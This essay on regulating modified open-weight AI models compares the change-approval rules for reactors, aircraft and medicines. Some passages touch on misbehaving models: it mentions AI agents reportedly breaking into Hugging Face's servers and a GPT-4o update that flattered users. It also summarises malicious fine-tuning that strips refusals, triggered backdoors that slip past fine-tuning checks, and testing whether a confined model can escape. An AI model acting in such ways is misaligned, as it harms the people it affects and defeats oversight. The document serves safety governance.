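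For severe harms, a developer needs to search deliberately for failures in both models, with the same effort and methods, and compare how much work it takes to break each one. If experts needed 200 hours to get past the original's safeguards and 20 hours for the modified version, the modification has weakened the safeguards, even if both models refuse every request in the standard test. Such comparisons are imprecise because they depend on luck and on who is searching, and because the experts learn from the first model they attack. To offset that learning, a developer could have two teams start with different models and then swap.

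Even a thorough search for failures can't establish a failure rate of one in a million. A developer who claims a rate that low has to rely mainly on something other than the model's refusals, such as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether, or barriers that would limit the damage when it fails.

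## How nuclear, aviation and drug regulators treat changes to approved products

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, medicines and medical devices have spent decades deciding which changes to an approved product need new approval. In all four fields, the company that wants the change normally makes the first judgement about whether it needs approval, and much of the regulation limits the company's discretion or requires it to record how it used that discretion. Williams and colleagues compare modified AI models with medicines and aircraft in particular.

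### Nuclear plants: eight questions

An American nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licence is based on a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents its designers considered and the calculations showing that it could cope with them. The operator must keep this report up to date. 10 CFR 50.59, published in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR) as *Changes, tests, and experiments*, sets out which changes need the NRC's permission.

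The operator first screens the change. The change needs further review only if it affects a function the safety report relies on, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. According to draft industry guidance published by the NRC (2016), the effect has to be adverse. A change to equipment that the report never mentions still needs further review if it indirectly harms a function that the report describes.

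If the change doesn't screen out, the operator answers eight questions. It must obtain a licence amendment before going ahead if any answer is yes, or if the change alters the technical specifications in the licence. The right-hand column gives a possible equivalent of each question for a modified AI model.

| Would the change... | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent? | Does a harm covered by the safety case become more likely? |
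| make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely? | Does a filter or a trained refusal fail more often? |
| make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse? | Does the same misuse do more damage? |
| make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse? | Does a failed safeguard now expose greater abilities? |
| make a new type of accident possible? | Can the model do a kind of harm that the case never considered? |
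| make a malfunction with a new result possible? | Can a safeguard fail in a new way? |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | Does a test score pass its limit, or does the limit have to move? |
| depart from the method of analysis in the report? | Has the developer changed the tests or the scoring? |

The security firm would answer yes to the seventh question, because its model is over the safety case's limit on hacking problems.

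The rule does not define "more than a minimal increase" with a number. For accident consequences, NRC staff and the industry agreed to limit each increase to 10% of the margin remaining before the regulatory limit, or to apply a guideline value for the particular accident if that is stricter. Suppose the calculated dose to people near the plant in an accident is 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25. The margin is 20, so a change could raise the dose by 2, to 7. The next change could add 1.8, which is 10% of the remaining 18. After ten such changes the dose would be about 18 rem, still under the limit but with about two-thirds of the margin gone, unless the guideline value had stopped the increases earlier. An advisory committee complained in a letter to the NRC that nobody had properly justified the 10% figure or explained how to manage a series of small changes. A regulator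 that let AI developers use a fixed share of the remaining margin for each change would face the same two complaints.

The operator must write down why it thinks no licence amendment is necessary. Under the rule in eCFR, it keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it also sends the NRC a short description of each change with a summary of the evaluation. NRC inspectors read only a sample of the evaluations, so most changes go ahead without anyone at the NRC studying them.

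### San Onofre

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. It worked through the eight questions and concluded that it needed amendments only for some technical specifications. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation and did not object. In January 2012 one of the new generators leaked. The radiation that escaped was trivial, but more than 100 tubes had worn against each other after less than a year of use. In June 2013 the company announced that it would close both reactors permanently.

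The cause was a design error that made conditions inside the generators harsher than the engineers expected. In an internal NRC review, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) argue that the rule was not to blame. An operator is supposed to establish that a change is safe before applying the eight questions, which determine only whether the NRC has to approve it. The NRC therefore kept the rule unchanged and planned better guidance and training.

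Edison's paperwork was also poor. Edison had switched from one structural analysis program to another and wrongly treated this as a change to part of a method, when it should have checked whether the NRC had approved the new program for that use. The NRC's inspector general also found at least 14 changed methods of analysis that Edison had left out of its screening. Dapas and colleagues say these problems were unrelated to the leak and stand by the conclusion that Edison didn't need a further amendment. But a former NRC official told the inspector general that a full amendment review might have exposed the design flaw, according to Utility Dive.

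A downstream developer could fail in the same way, by answering every question honestly but relying on a faulty test. A list of questions doesn't protect against that unless somebody also checks the tests.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed loosening the rule. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let an operator show that a change makes accidents or malfunctions no more than minimally more likely by calculating its effect on the frequency of core damage and the frequency of a large early release of radiation. The operator would need a risk model that the NRC had accepted in an earlier application, and the change would have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection. Operators could also adopt new methods of analysis without asking the NRC first, if they checked each method through a process the NRC had approved for it. Nuclear News' *A closer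 look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 31 August.

An AI regulator couldn't copy the first idea, because nobody has an accepted way to calculate how often a language model will contribute to a catastrophe. The second looks more useful. A regulator could approve a developer's process for testing modified models and then inspect whether the developer follows it, which would suit a company that retrains a model every week.

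### Aircraft and the supplemental type certificate

An aircraft design needs a type certificate showing that it meets the safety rules before anyone can use it commercially. Under the American rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a design change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and major otherwise.

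In US aviation, the certificate holder classifies its own change as minor or major. The regulator, the FAA, also lets some holders approve minor changes themselves before sending in any data. For a major change, the applicant has to supply supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules, and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA delegates much of the detailed checking to approved engineers and companies.

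Only the holder of an aircraft's type certificate can amend it. Any other company that wants to make a major change to the aircraft applies for a supplemental type certificate. Companies use these for changes such as winglets, cargo doors and satellite antennas. The holder of the supplemental certificate has to report serious defects in its modification and give written permission to anyone who installs it. The installer has to check that the modification is compatible with any changes other companies have already made to that particular aircraft. The owner keeps a record of each major alteration and hands it over when selling the aircraft.

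Regulators also have to decide which edition of the safety rules applies to a changed product. If the FAA considers a change "significant", the changed parts generally have to meet the current rules instead of the older ones under which the aircraft was certified. The FAA considers each change together with all earlier relevant changes, so a series of small changes can add up to a significant one. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used in the original certification no longer hold. The last condition is very similar to checking whether the assumptions of an AI safety case still hold. Under the same rule for AI, a significant modification of a three-year-old model would have to pass today's tests.

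The supplemental certificate is the closest match to the proposed duties, since it exists for third parties who modify another company's product. Williams and colleagues emphasise that it covers the effect on the original aircraft as well as the new part. The entertainment system on Swissair's MD-11 aircraft shows how this process can go wrong. A third party installed it under a supplemental certificate, after a company acting on the FAA's behalf had approved the design. Its wiring bypassed the switch that pilots expected to cut power to the cabin if they smelled smoke. In September 1998, Swissair flight 111 caught fire and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators found signs of arcing on one of the system's cables near the probable origin of the fire, but couldn't establish that the arcing started it. The system worked as entertainment but broke an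 assumption behind the crew's smoke checklist. A developer who adds tools to a model could similarly break an assumption in the original developer's monitoring.

Williams and colleagues also say that a very extensive change, such as a fundamental redesign of flight control software, may require a new type certificate. The threshold is higher than their example suggests. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 by amending a certificate from 1967, even though the aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers didn't know. Two crashes then killed 346 people. The FAA had in effect assessed an earlier version of the modification, and regulators of AI face the same risk if a developer keeps fine-tuning a model after its final safety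 test.

### Medicines: classes of change

In the EU, a company that wants to change an approved medicine applies for a "variation". The European Commission publishes a long list of typical changes and the class each belongs to:

| Class | Example | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Type IA | Tightening a limit in the product's specification | Makes the change and reports it afterwards, usually in an annual update |
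| Type IB | Extending the shelf life on the basis of new stability data | Notifies the authority and waits 30 days for an objection |
| Type II | Adding a new medical use | Waits for approval, typically for two months or more |
| Extension | A new strength, or an injection in place of a tablet | Applies much as it would for a new medicine |

The company classifies each change, and the authority can reject its classification. A change that isn't on the list is normally Type IB, which means the company must notify the regulator and wait before making it. The company keeps the supporting data, and inspectors compare its manufacturing records with the approved file.

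This is a sensible model for a tiered system, but it depends on regulators having seen thousands of similar changes. They know fairly well how a longer shelf life can affect a tablet. They could infer little from an equivalent entry for AI, such as "adapter fine-tuning on medical dialogues", since two medical versions of the same Llama model differed enormously in how often they gave unsafe answers. AI models also have no initial approval for a variation to amend. Williams and colleagues recognise this, and suggest re-approval of major modifications only if foundation models come to need approval before release.

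### Medicines: the equivalence test for generics

A generic medicine is a copy made by another company, usually after the patent has expired. Its maker doesn't have to repeat the original's clinical trials, but must show that the copy has the same active ingredient, form and strength, and delivers the ingredient into the blood in the same way, a property called bioequivalence.

In the usual study, healthy volunteers take both the generic and the original drug on separate occasions, and researchers measure how much of the drug is in their blood over time. For both total exposure and peak concentration, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for ratios, because 1/0.8 is 1.25. Non-inferiority tests, which are similar but one-sided, could compare a modified AI model with its original.

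People often take the limits to mean that a generic can deliver 20% less of the drug. In practice the average has to be much closer to 100%, because the whole interval must fit. Suppose that the same person's exposure typically varies by about 20% from one occasion to the next:

| Average ratio | Volunteers | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24 | 86.1% to 104.8% | Pass |
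| 88% | 24 | 79.8% to 97.1% | Fail |
| 88% | 48 | 82.2% to 94.2% | Pass |

The second and third rows describe the same product, but the larger study passes because it rules out a big difference more convincingly. Regulators use narrower limits, often about 90% to 111%, for drugs where a small difference in dose matters a lot.

The generic's maker runs or commissions the study, and the regulator reviews it before the product goes on sale. In the US, the testing site has to keep samples of the products it tested for at least five years so that an inspector can check them later. The AI equivalent would be to keep the exact weights that produced each set of test results.

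In one failure, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the 300 mg tablet of Budeprion XL, a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, in 2006 based on a study of the 150 mg tablet, reasoning that the two had the same formulation. Patients complained that the 300 mg tablet didn't work properly. The FDA eventually ran its own study, found that the tablet produced a much lower peak concentration than the original drug, and announced in 2012 that it was not equivalent to Wellbutrin XL. A developer would be taking the same shortcut if they tested the small model in a family and assumed that the same fine-tuning affects the large one similarly.

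In 2017, Merck introduced a new version of Levothyrox, a thyroid medicine sold in France, with different inactive ingredients. Its study had shown that the old and new versions were bioequivalent on average, within the narrower limits, but had not established that they were equivalent for each patient. More than 30,000 patients reported side effects. A later reanalysis found that over half the volunteers in the study had individual ratios outside those limits, although ordinary variation from one dose to the next may explain much of that. Whether the new formula caused the symptoms remains disputed.

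Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer could show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, much as a generic's maker shows that its product has the same effect. The comparison holds only in part, because the maker of a generic wants no difference at all, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model wants to change it. The security firm could use an equivalence test for its model's refusals of fraud requests, but not of hacking requests. A better comparison is the EU's "hybrid" application, for a product that deliberately differs from an existing medicine, perhaps in its strength or use. The applicant relies on the original's data where the products are alike and supplies its own studies where they aren't. A downstream developer would reuse a safety case in roughly the same way.

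### Medical devices that keep learning

The FDA also regulates medical devices, including software that uses AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so one that wants to retrain its software regularly could have to apply repeatedly. In 2022 Congress let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan instead. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes planned in the initial assessment.

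The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, final since December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

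For example, a company might sell software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining for new brands of scanner, provided the new version still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If a version detects only 88%, the company can't release it under the plan. Extending the software to look for tumours would be a new use and need a new application.

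The manufacturer decides whether an update fits the plan and documents the result in its quality system, which FDA inspectors can examine. These plans are too recent to have produced a well-known failure, but the older practice of letting manufacturers decide whether a change needs clearance has produced one. Olympus redesigned a duodenoscope, a flexible instrument that doctors pass down a patient's throat, and began selling it in the US in 2010 after concluding that it didn't need a new clearance. The FDA later disagreed. The instrument was hard to clean, and hospitals traced outbreaks of drug-resistant infections to it, including one in Los Angeles in which two patients died. An FDA review might not have prevented this, since older duodenoscopes were also hard to clean, but someone outside the company would at least have looked at the new design.

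A change control plan covers changes by the device's own manufacturer. A third party who significantly alters someone else's device takes on a manufacturer's duties. For foundation models, such plans would work best if the original developer wrote the plan and let others make the changes it allowed. This would only be possible for changes the developer could describe and test in advance.

### What AI has only in part

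All these regimes start from a documented design. A hash identifies a model's weights more precisely than any drawing identifies an aircraft. But a reactor's safety report also describes what each part is for, so an operator can screen out a minor change, such as a new door handle, within minutes. Nobody can say what each part of a model's weights is for. Screening would work better for scaffolding, where a developer can list the tools and permissions and see which are new.

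Regulators in the older industries also know most of the ways their products fail. Asking whether a change could cause a new type of accident is useful in nuclear regulation because engineers have spent decades adding to the list of known types. For language models, the list of known failures is short and still growing quickly. Few people expected emergent misalignment, for example. New reactor designs may be a fairer comparison than old ones. The NRC acknowledges that new designs often lack extensive experimental data when they are first licensed, and it wants to let operators improve their methods of analysis as data comes in.

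For AI models, the hardest thing to supply is a measurable stand-in for harm. Blood concentration can stand in for a generic drug's effect because the active ingredient is the same as in the original, so the same amount reaching the blood at the same rate can be expected to have the same effect. No comparable reasoning connects a benchmark score to harm. A few narrow measures come closer, such as whether a model can complete a specified attack on a realistic copy of a network, but each covers only one danger.

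The number of companies also differs greatly. The US has fewer than 100 operating power reactors, and every operator depends on its licence, so it is reasonable to let operators judge changes first and to inspect only a sample. At the 2026 rate, nearly 150,000 Qwen derivatives would appear on Hugging Face in a 24-month reporting period. Most of their developers have no licence, no safety engineer and little to lose if they misjudge a change. The contrast with medical software is less extreme because many of its makers are small, but they still need the FDA's permission before they can sell most products that carry much risk.

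None of these regimes uses the amount of work behind a change as the main test of whether it needs approval. Dapas and colleagues state that the nuclear threshold doesn't depend on a modification's size or complexity, and the definition of a minor change to an aircraft is based on the change's effect on flight. The EU's one-third rule for general-purpose models is unusual in its emphasis on computation. An aircraft engineer would class a change that removed a safeguard as major, even if it was only one line of code.

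## What the original developer would have to supply

A downstream developer can measure an open-weight model, but measurements alone won't show whether the original safety case still holds. The downstream developer also needs the limits, assumptions and tests behind that case, which often only the original developer has.

### The minimum extract

The downstream developer doesn't need the whole safety case. An extract with these five items would usually be enough:

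| Item | What the downstream developer does with it | What the original developer could supply if the item is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and their limits | Finds out which scores the modified model must stay below | The limit without the full reasoning behind it |
| Assumptions about users, tools, safeguards and testing | Checks which ones the modification breaks | A general description of monitoring, without its blind spots |
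| Test sets | Repeats the tests on the modified model | A service that runs the tests and returns scores |
| Baseline results | Separates the effect of its own changes from what was there before | A range, or the distance from the limit |
| Modifications already considered | Avoids repeating work | The kind and amount of each modification, without the method |

The extract has to apply to particular weights. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), a Help Net Security article, describes guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures for this purpose. A signature can confirm that a downloaded file is the one the original developer published, which testing cannot do.

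*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, partly to find out whether safety scores are repeatable when only incidental details change, such as the random seed used in training. Along with its baseline scores, the original developer should therefore state its test settings, how many times it ran each test and how much the results varied. If the security firm's original model refused 96% of harmful requests on average, but anywhere from 93% to 98% in single runs, one run at 94% after fine-tuning is very little evidence that the model has become less safe.

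The list of modifications already considered should include the ones that went badly. For example, a downstream hospital would learn a lot from a note that medical fine-tuning had cut refusals by ten points. The original developer could also state which changes would make each test result out of date. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release.

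### Secrecy and independent assessors

Original developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. A biology test with detailed marking notes could help someone who wants to make a pathogen, and a full account of how testers got past a model's refusals would help others do the same. Published questions also end up in training data, so later models may score well from memory. Training methods and data are also valuable trade secrets.

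The original developer may also compete with the developer modifying its model. OpenAI, for example, has its own security version of GPT-5.6, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). A company in that position has little reason to help prove that a rival's hacking model is safe.

A regulator or independent assessor could make the comparison instead. The original developer would give the assessor its full safety case, the confidential tests and access to the original model. The downstream developer would provide the modified model and a list of its changes. The assessor would test both models under the same conditions and report the result for each claim in the safety case. The security firm might learn that its model was over the limit for hacking and well under the limit for biological weapons, without seeing any of the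 test questions.

For open-weight models, this assessor would need the weights. Tse and colleagues argue that audits of these models require full access, because attackers can change the weights directly. The assessor should also limit how often a developer can submit new versions, so that developers can't keep adjusting a model until it passes.

Testing the model won't confirm what the original developer says about its training data. Cryptographers are working on "proof of training", which would let a developer prove that it had left out certain data without revealing the rest. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says this currently takes too much computation for training runs with trillions of data points. For now, an assessor would have to inspect the developer's records.

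### Permitted ranges

An original developer could spare many others this work by testing modifications itself and publishing a range that its safety case covers. Suppose that the developer of the security firm's original model had fine-tuned it on increasing amounts of hacking data before release, with these invented results:

| Tokens of hacking data | Score on the hacking problems |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
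| 1 million | 16% |
| 10 million | 29% |
| 100 million | 50% |

The limit is 40%, so the developer might permit up to 10 million tokens of such data. That would leave a buffer of 11 percentage points for measurement error and for people who are better at fine-tuning. The security firm, with 100 million tokens, would know before spending anything on training that it was outside the range.

Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require larger buffers from original developers who allow more kinds of modification. Regulators could also require licences to state "safe parameters" and the point at which a downstream developer has probably used up the buffer. Several companies already include buffers when they assess their models' capabilities.

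Nobody can prove that a given amount of fine-tuning is harmless, so a permitted range is only as reliable as the experiments behind it. The range may also need to differ between claims. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can make refusals collapse, so an original developer might permit a lot of fine-tuning under its biology claim and none under its refusal claim. Everyone who fine-tuned the model would then have to retest refusals, but they could skip the biology test, which is much harder to run.

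Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act similarly gives advance clearance to planned changes in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, if the technical documentation describes the changes. This suits a recruitment tool that keeps adjusting to new applications in ways its vendor can describe. It would suit a foundation model less well, because strangers will change the model in thousands of ways that its developer can't list. The alternative is to find out how dangerous anyone could make the model with a chosen amount of effort.

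### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which it calls "malicious fine-tuning".

They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They made one version that no longer refused requests and trained others to be as capable as possible in each field, with tools such as a web browser. They compared the results with three open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it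 can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities survived.

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the others. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, with a browser.

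The hacking results were weaker. On professional-level security challenges, the fine-tuned model's improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The fine-tuned model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, and more security training did little to fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

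OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

For a company that fine-tunes gpt-oss for laboratory work, this comes close to advance clearance for biological risk. OpenAI's own specialists couldn't get the model past the threshold even with a large budget, so a small company is unlikely to do it by accident. The tests also covered the model without its refusals, which is the kind of evidence Williams and colleagues' possible exemption would require. But the tests did not cover other harms, such as fraud or sexual imagery.

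Even in biology and hacking, OpenAI may have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, that their scaffolding was simple, and that they didn't restore the hazardous documents they had filtered out of the original training data. Scaffolding has presumably improved since then and might elicit more capability from the same weights. Advance clearance therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a statement of which tools it covers.

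The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. If each new release is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable releases could eventually reach High. Wallace and colleagues recommend also considering absolute risk, which a safety case could do by setting a fixed limit.

### Since gpt-oss

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test in 2026. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, though they selected the models for their survey in October 2025.

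The framework by Tse and colleagues is the clearest sign that this could change. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. The two organisations call worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before an open-weight release and want stricter capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. The framework gives no test results of its own. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

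OpenAI retested GPT-5.6-Cyber before launching it and found that it reached the High threshold for hacking but not Critical, the same result as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm would have to make a similar comparison, but OpenAI already had the tests, the baseline and the weights.

An original developer could also make its model safer to modify by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. According to Casper and colleagues, some models trained on filtered data have withstood thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. But the results depend on how developers filter. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related training datasets for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Filtering also does little to reduce the risks of scaffolding. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, a model that knew nothing about biological threats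 could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer. A developer could therefore reasonably approve fine-tuning because the training data was filtered, but that would not justify approving a connection to a scientific library.

### Fine-tuning through an interface

An original developer that keeps the weights can examine each modification and withdraw it later, so it doesn't have to foresee them all. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss, whose larger model had more than three million downloads a month.

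*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the usual checks on fine-tuning through an interface: filtering the customer's training data, testing the fine-tuned model and moderating its use. Microsoft does the first two automatically on its Azure service. If the data contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found, such as violence or self-harm. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

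These checks can miss an attacker who uses training data that looks innocent, or who trains a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger. Limits on the amount of data wouldn't stop every attack either, since OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of only ten examples.

An honest customer may also find it hard to use the results as evidence. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that a model had failed OpenAI's safety tests even though the same data and settings had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this happening again. A customer told only that a model passed or failed can't tell whether the model or the test has changed. For a safety case, the customer would need a dated report with the test version and a result for each claim.

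Fewer customers may have access to such checks in future. In January 2024, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) listed six companies that offered fine-tuning or planned to: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon. A later comparison by the Future of Life Institute, from around the end of 2025, shows how much their offers differed:

| Developer | What outsiders could modify |
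|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon |
| OpenAI | The GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini through its own interface; the weights of gpt-oss |
| Google | Several Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro, through its own interface; the weights of Gemma |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai | The weights of their frontier models |

OpenAI has since announced that it will restrict self-service fine-tuning from 6 January 2027. According to an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing fine-tuned models will keep running until the company retires their base models. Some customers will presumably move to open-weight models, where the original developer checks nothing, so they would depend much more on a good extract from its safety case.

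### Article 53 and recital 109

Article 53 of the EU AI Act already requires original developers to share some information. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes its testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also give some information to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems.

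The second duty is of limited use for a safety case. The minimum information the Act requires for these companies includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture and the type of data used to train it, but not the results of safety tests. Article 53 also protects trade secrets. So the authorities can demand the evaluation results while a downstream developer can't, which is another reason to let an authority make the comparison. Providers of free and open-source models have neither duty unless the model has systemic risk.

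Recital 109 is the basis for the rule that a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification. Its copyright policy and training data summary likewise need to cover only the data it used. This is sensible for documents, because a reader can look at both sets together, but risks can't be added up so easily. The security firm's dataset is harmless by itself and the original model was poor at hacking, yet the combination exceeded the limit. The duties for models with systemic risk do cover the combination.

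### Shared compliance

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a fuller division of the work, which they call "federated compliance". The original developer would test its model in a general setting with standard benchmarks and publish the results. The modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. A new database would record general-purpose models and their modifications. Each company's duties would grow with the extent of the modification and the likelihood and severity of harm. Small companies would have simpler procedures but remain liable.

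Someone would also keep a copy of the original model. If the modified version produced something harmful, an investigator could give the original the same input to find out whether the problem was already there. Hacker and Holweg imagine a fine-tuned model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because its new training data contained news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. If the original model does not make the accusation, the fault probably lies with the fine-tuning.

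If the original model behaves well under standard test conditions, it is reasonable to blame the modification for false accusations, but much less so for dangerous abilities that refusals had been hiding. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the maliciously fine-tuned version did better than experts. Based on a standard test of the original, the modifier would have received all the blame, even though much of the knowledge was probably in the weights already. The original developer should therefore also test a version without refusals.

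### Forbidding modification

An original developer that fears liability could avoid much of this work by forbidding all modification. Williams and colleagues warn that rules on original developers could encourage such bans and so prevent many useful modifications.

A company that keeps its model weights private can enforce a ban by not offering fine-tuning. Its customers then depend on whatever safeguards it chooses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on advanced closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's efforts to investigate, and it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

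If a developer releases a model's weights openly, a licence that bans modification would mainly stop people who obey licences. EU law also discourages such a ban, because the European Commission doesn't regard a licence as free and open-source unless it allows modification. A developer that forbids modification therefore loses the exemption from Article 53's documentation duties. A free and open-source licence may still restrict particularly dangerous uses, as long as the restrictions are proportionate.

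A developer could also clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU, that company legally becomes the model's provider, even though it may know very little about how the model was made.

A regulator could refuse to count a ban on modification as a safeguard in the original safety case unless the developer can enforce it. It could also reduce the original developer's liability for modifications outside a published and properly tested range. But this would tempt developers to publish ranges so narrow that they amount to a ban. To counter this, the regulator could require the range to cover any modification the developer advertises. A company that promotes its model as easy to adapt for hospitals would then have to test how medical fine-tuning affects it.

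## Confining a modified model to a restricted environment

Williams and colleagues would let a developer contain the added risk by confining the modified model to a restricted environment, but they don't specify what the environment would have to achieve. The security firm needs to know this because its model solves 55% of the expert hacking problems, above the original safety case's limit of 40%, and it has to show that its closed network makes up for the difference.

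### What confinement limits

A restricted environment limits who can use a model, for what purpose and with which connections to the outside world, and it enforces those limits. For the security firm, with some more invented details, they might look like this:

| Subject | The firm's limit | How the firm enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 named analysts | Personal accounts, on terminals in a locked room |
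| Purposes | Finding flaws in software whose owner has agreed in writing | A client number for every job; a colleague reviews a sample |
| Inputs | Clients' software and the analysts' questions | One transfer machine that scans and logs each file |
| Tools | One test machine for running code | No other tools installed |
| Network connections | None outside the closed network | No cable or wireless link to any other network |
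| Copies of the weights | One in use and one backup | Encrypted disks and a list of hashes |
| Time | 12 months, then a new decision | Accounts that expire on a fixed date |

The restriction on purpose is the hardest of these to enforce, because an analyst checking a bank's payment system asks the model the same questions as someone planning to rob the bank. The firm can control purpose only indirectly, mostly by controlling which software enters the network.

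Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards inside a model, such as trained refusals, but it can't connect a confined model to an outside network. However, confinement doesn't restrict a stolen copy that is run elsewhere, whereas refusals are part of the weights and are copied with them.

Licence terms alone do not confine a model. A licence that permits only "authorised security testing" places no technical limits on the customer's machine. At most, it gives the developer grounds to sue after a breach, if the developer can find the customer. Williams and colleagues list customer vetting, monitoring and licence terms as separate duties that a regulator could place on original developers. All three can support confinement, but a model is not confined if a vetted customer runs it under a strict licence on a machine with an ordinary internet connection.

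### The safety argument for the security firm

A developer who relies on confinement concedes that the modified model may be more dangerous than the original. It argues that serious harm would also take access to the model, a connection to a target or a large scale of use, and that the setting denies these. For the firm, the argument needs at least these premises:

| Premise | Evidence the firm would need |
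|---|---|
| Only the 40 analysts can send requests to the model | Accounts checked against the staff list; failed attempts to log in by a hired tester |
| The model and its tools can't reach any outside system | Connection tests from every machine before each job; escape attempts by the modified model itself |
| No copy of the weights can leave | An inventory of all copies, including backups; a cap on outgoing data |
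| The material that does leave can't do serious harm | A log of outgoing files; a person's check that each report covers only the client's own software |
| The firm would notice a failure and stop the model in time | Practice alarms, with the time from alarm to halt |

In the escape attempts, the model should have the same tools and computing time as it will have at work.

The premise about outgoing material is easy to overlook. A bank that hires the firm wants a list of the weaknesses in its payment system, with proof that they are real. Until the bank fixes those weaknesses, a thief could also use the list. The firm can't keep the list on the closed network because it has to deliver it to the bank. It can encrypt each report and send it only to the software's owner. The firm's logs need similar care, since they record every unfixed flaw the model has found.

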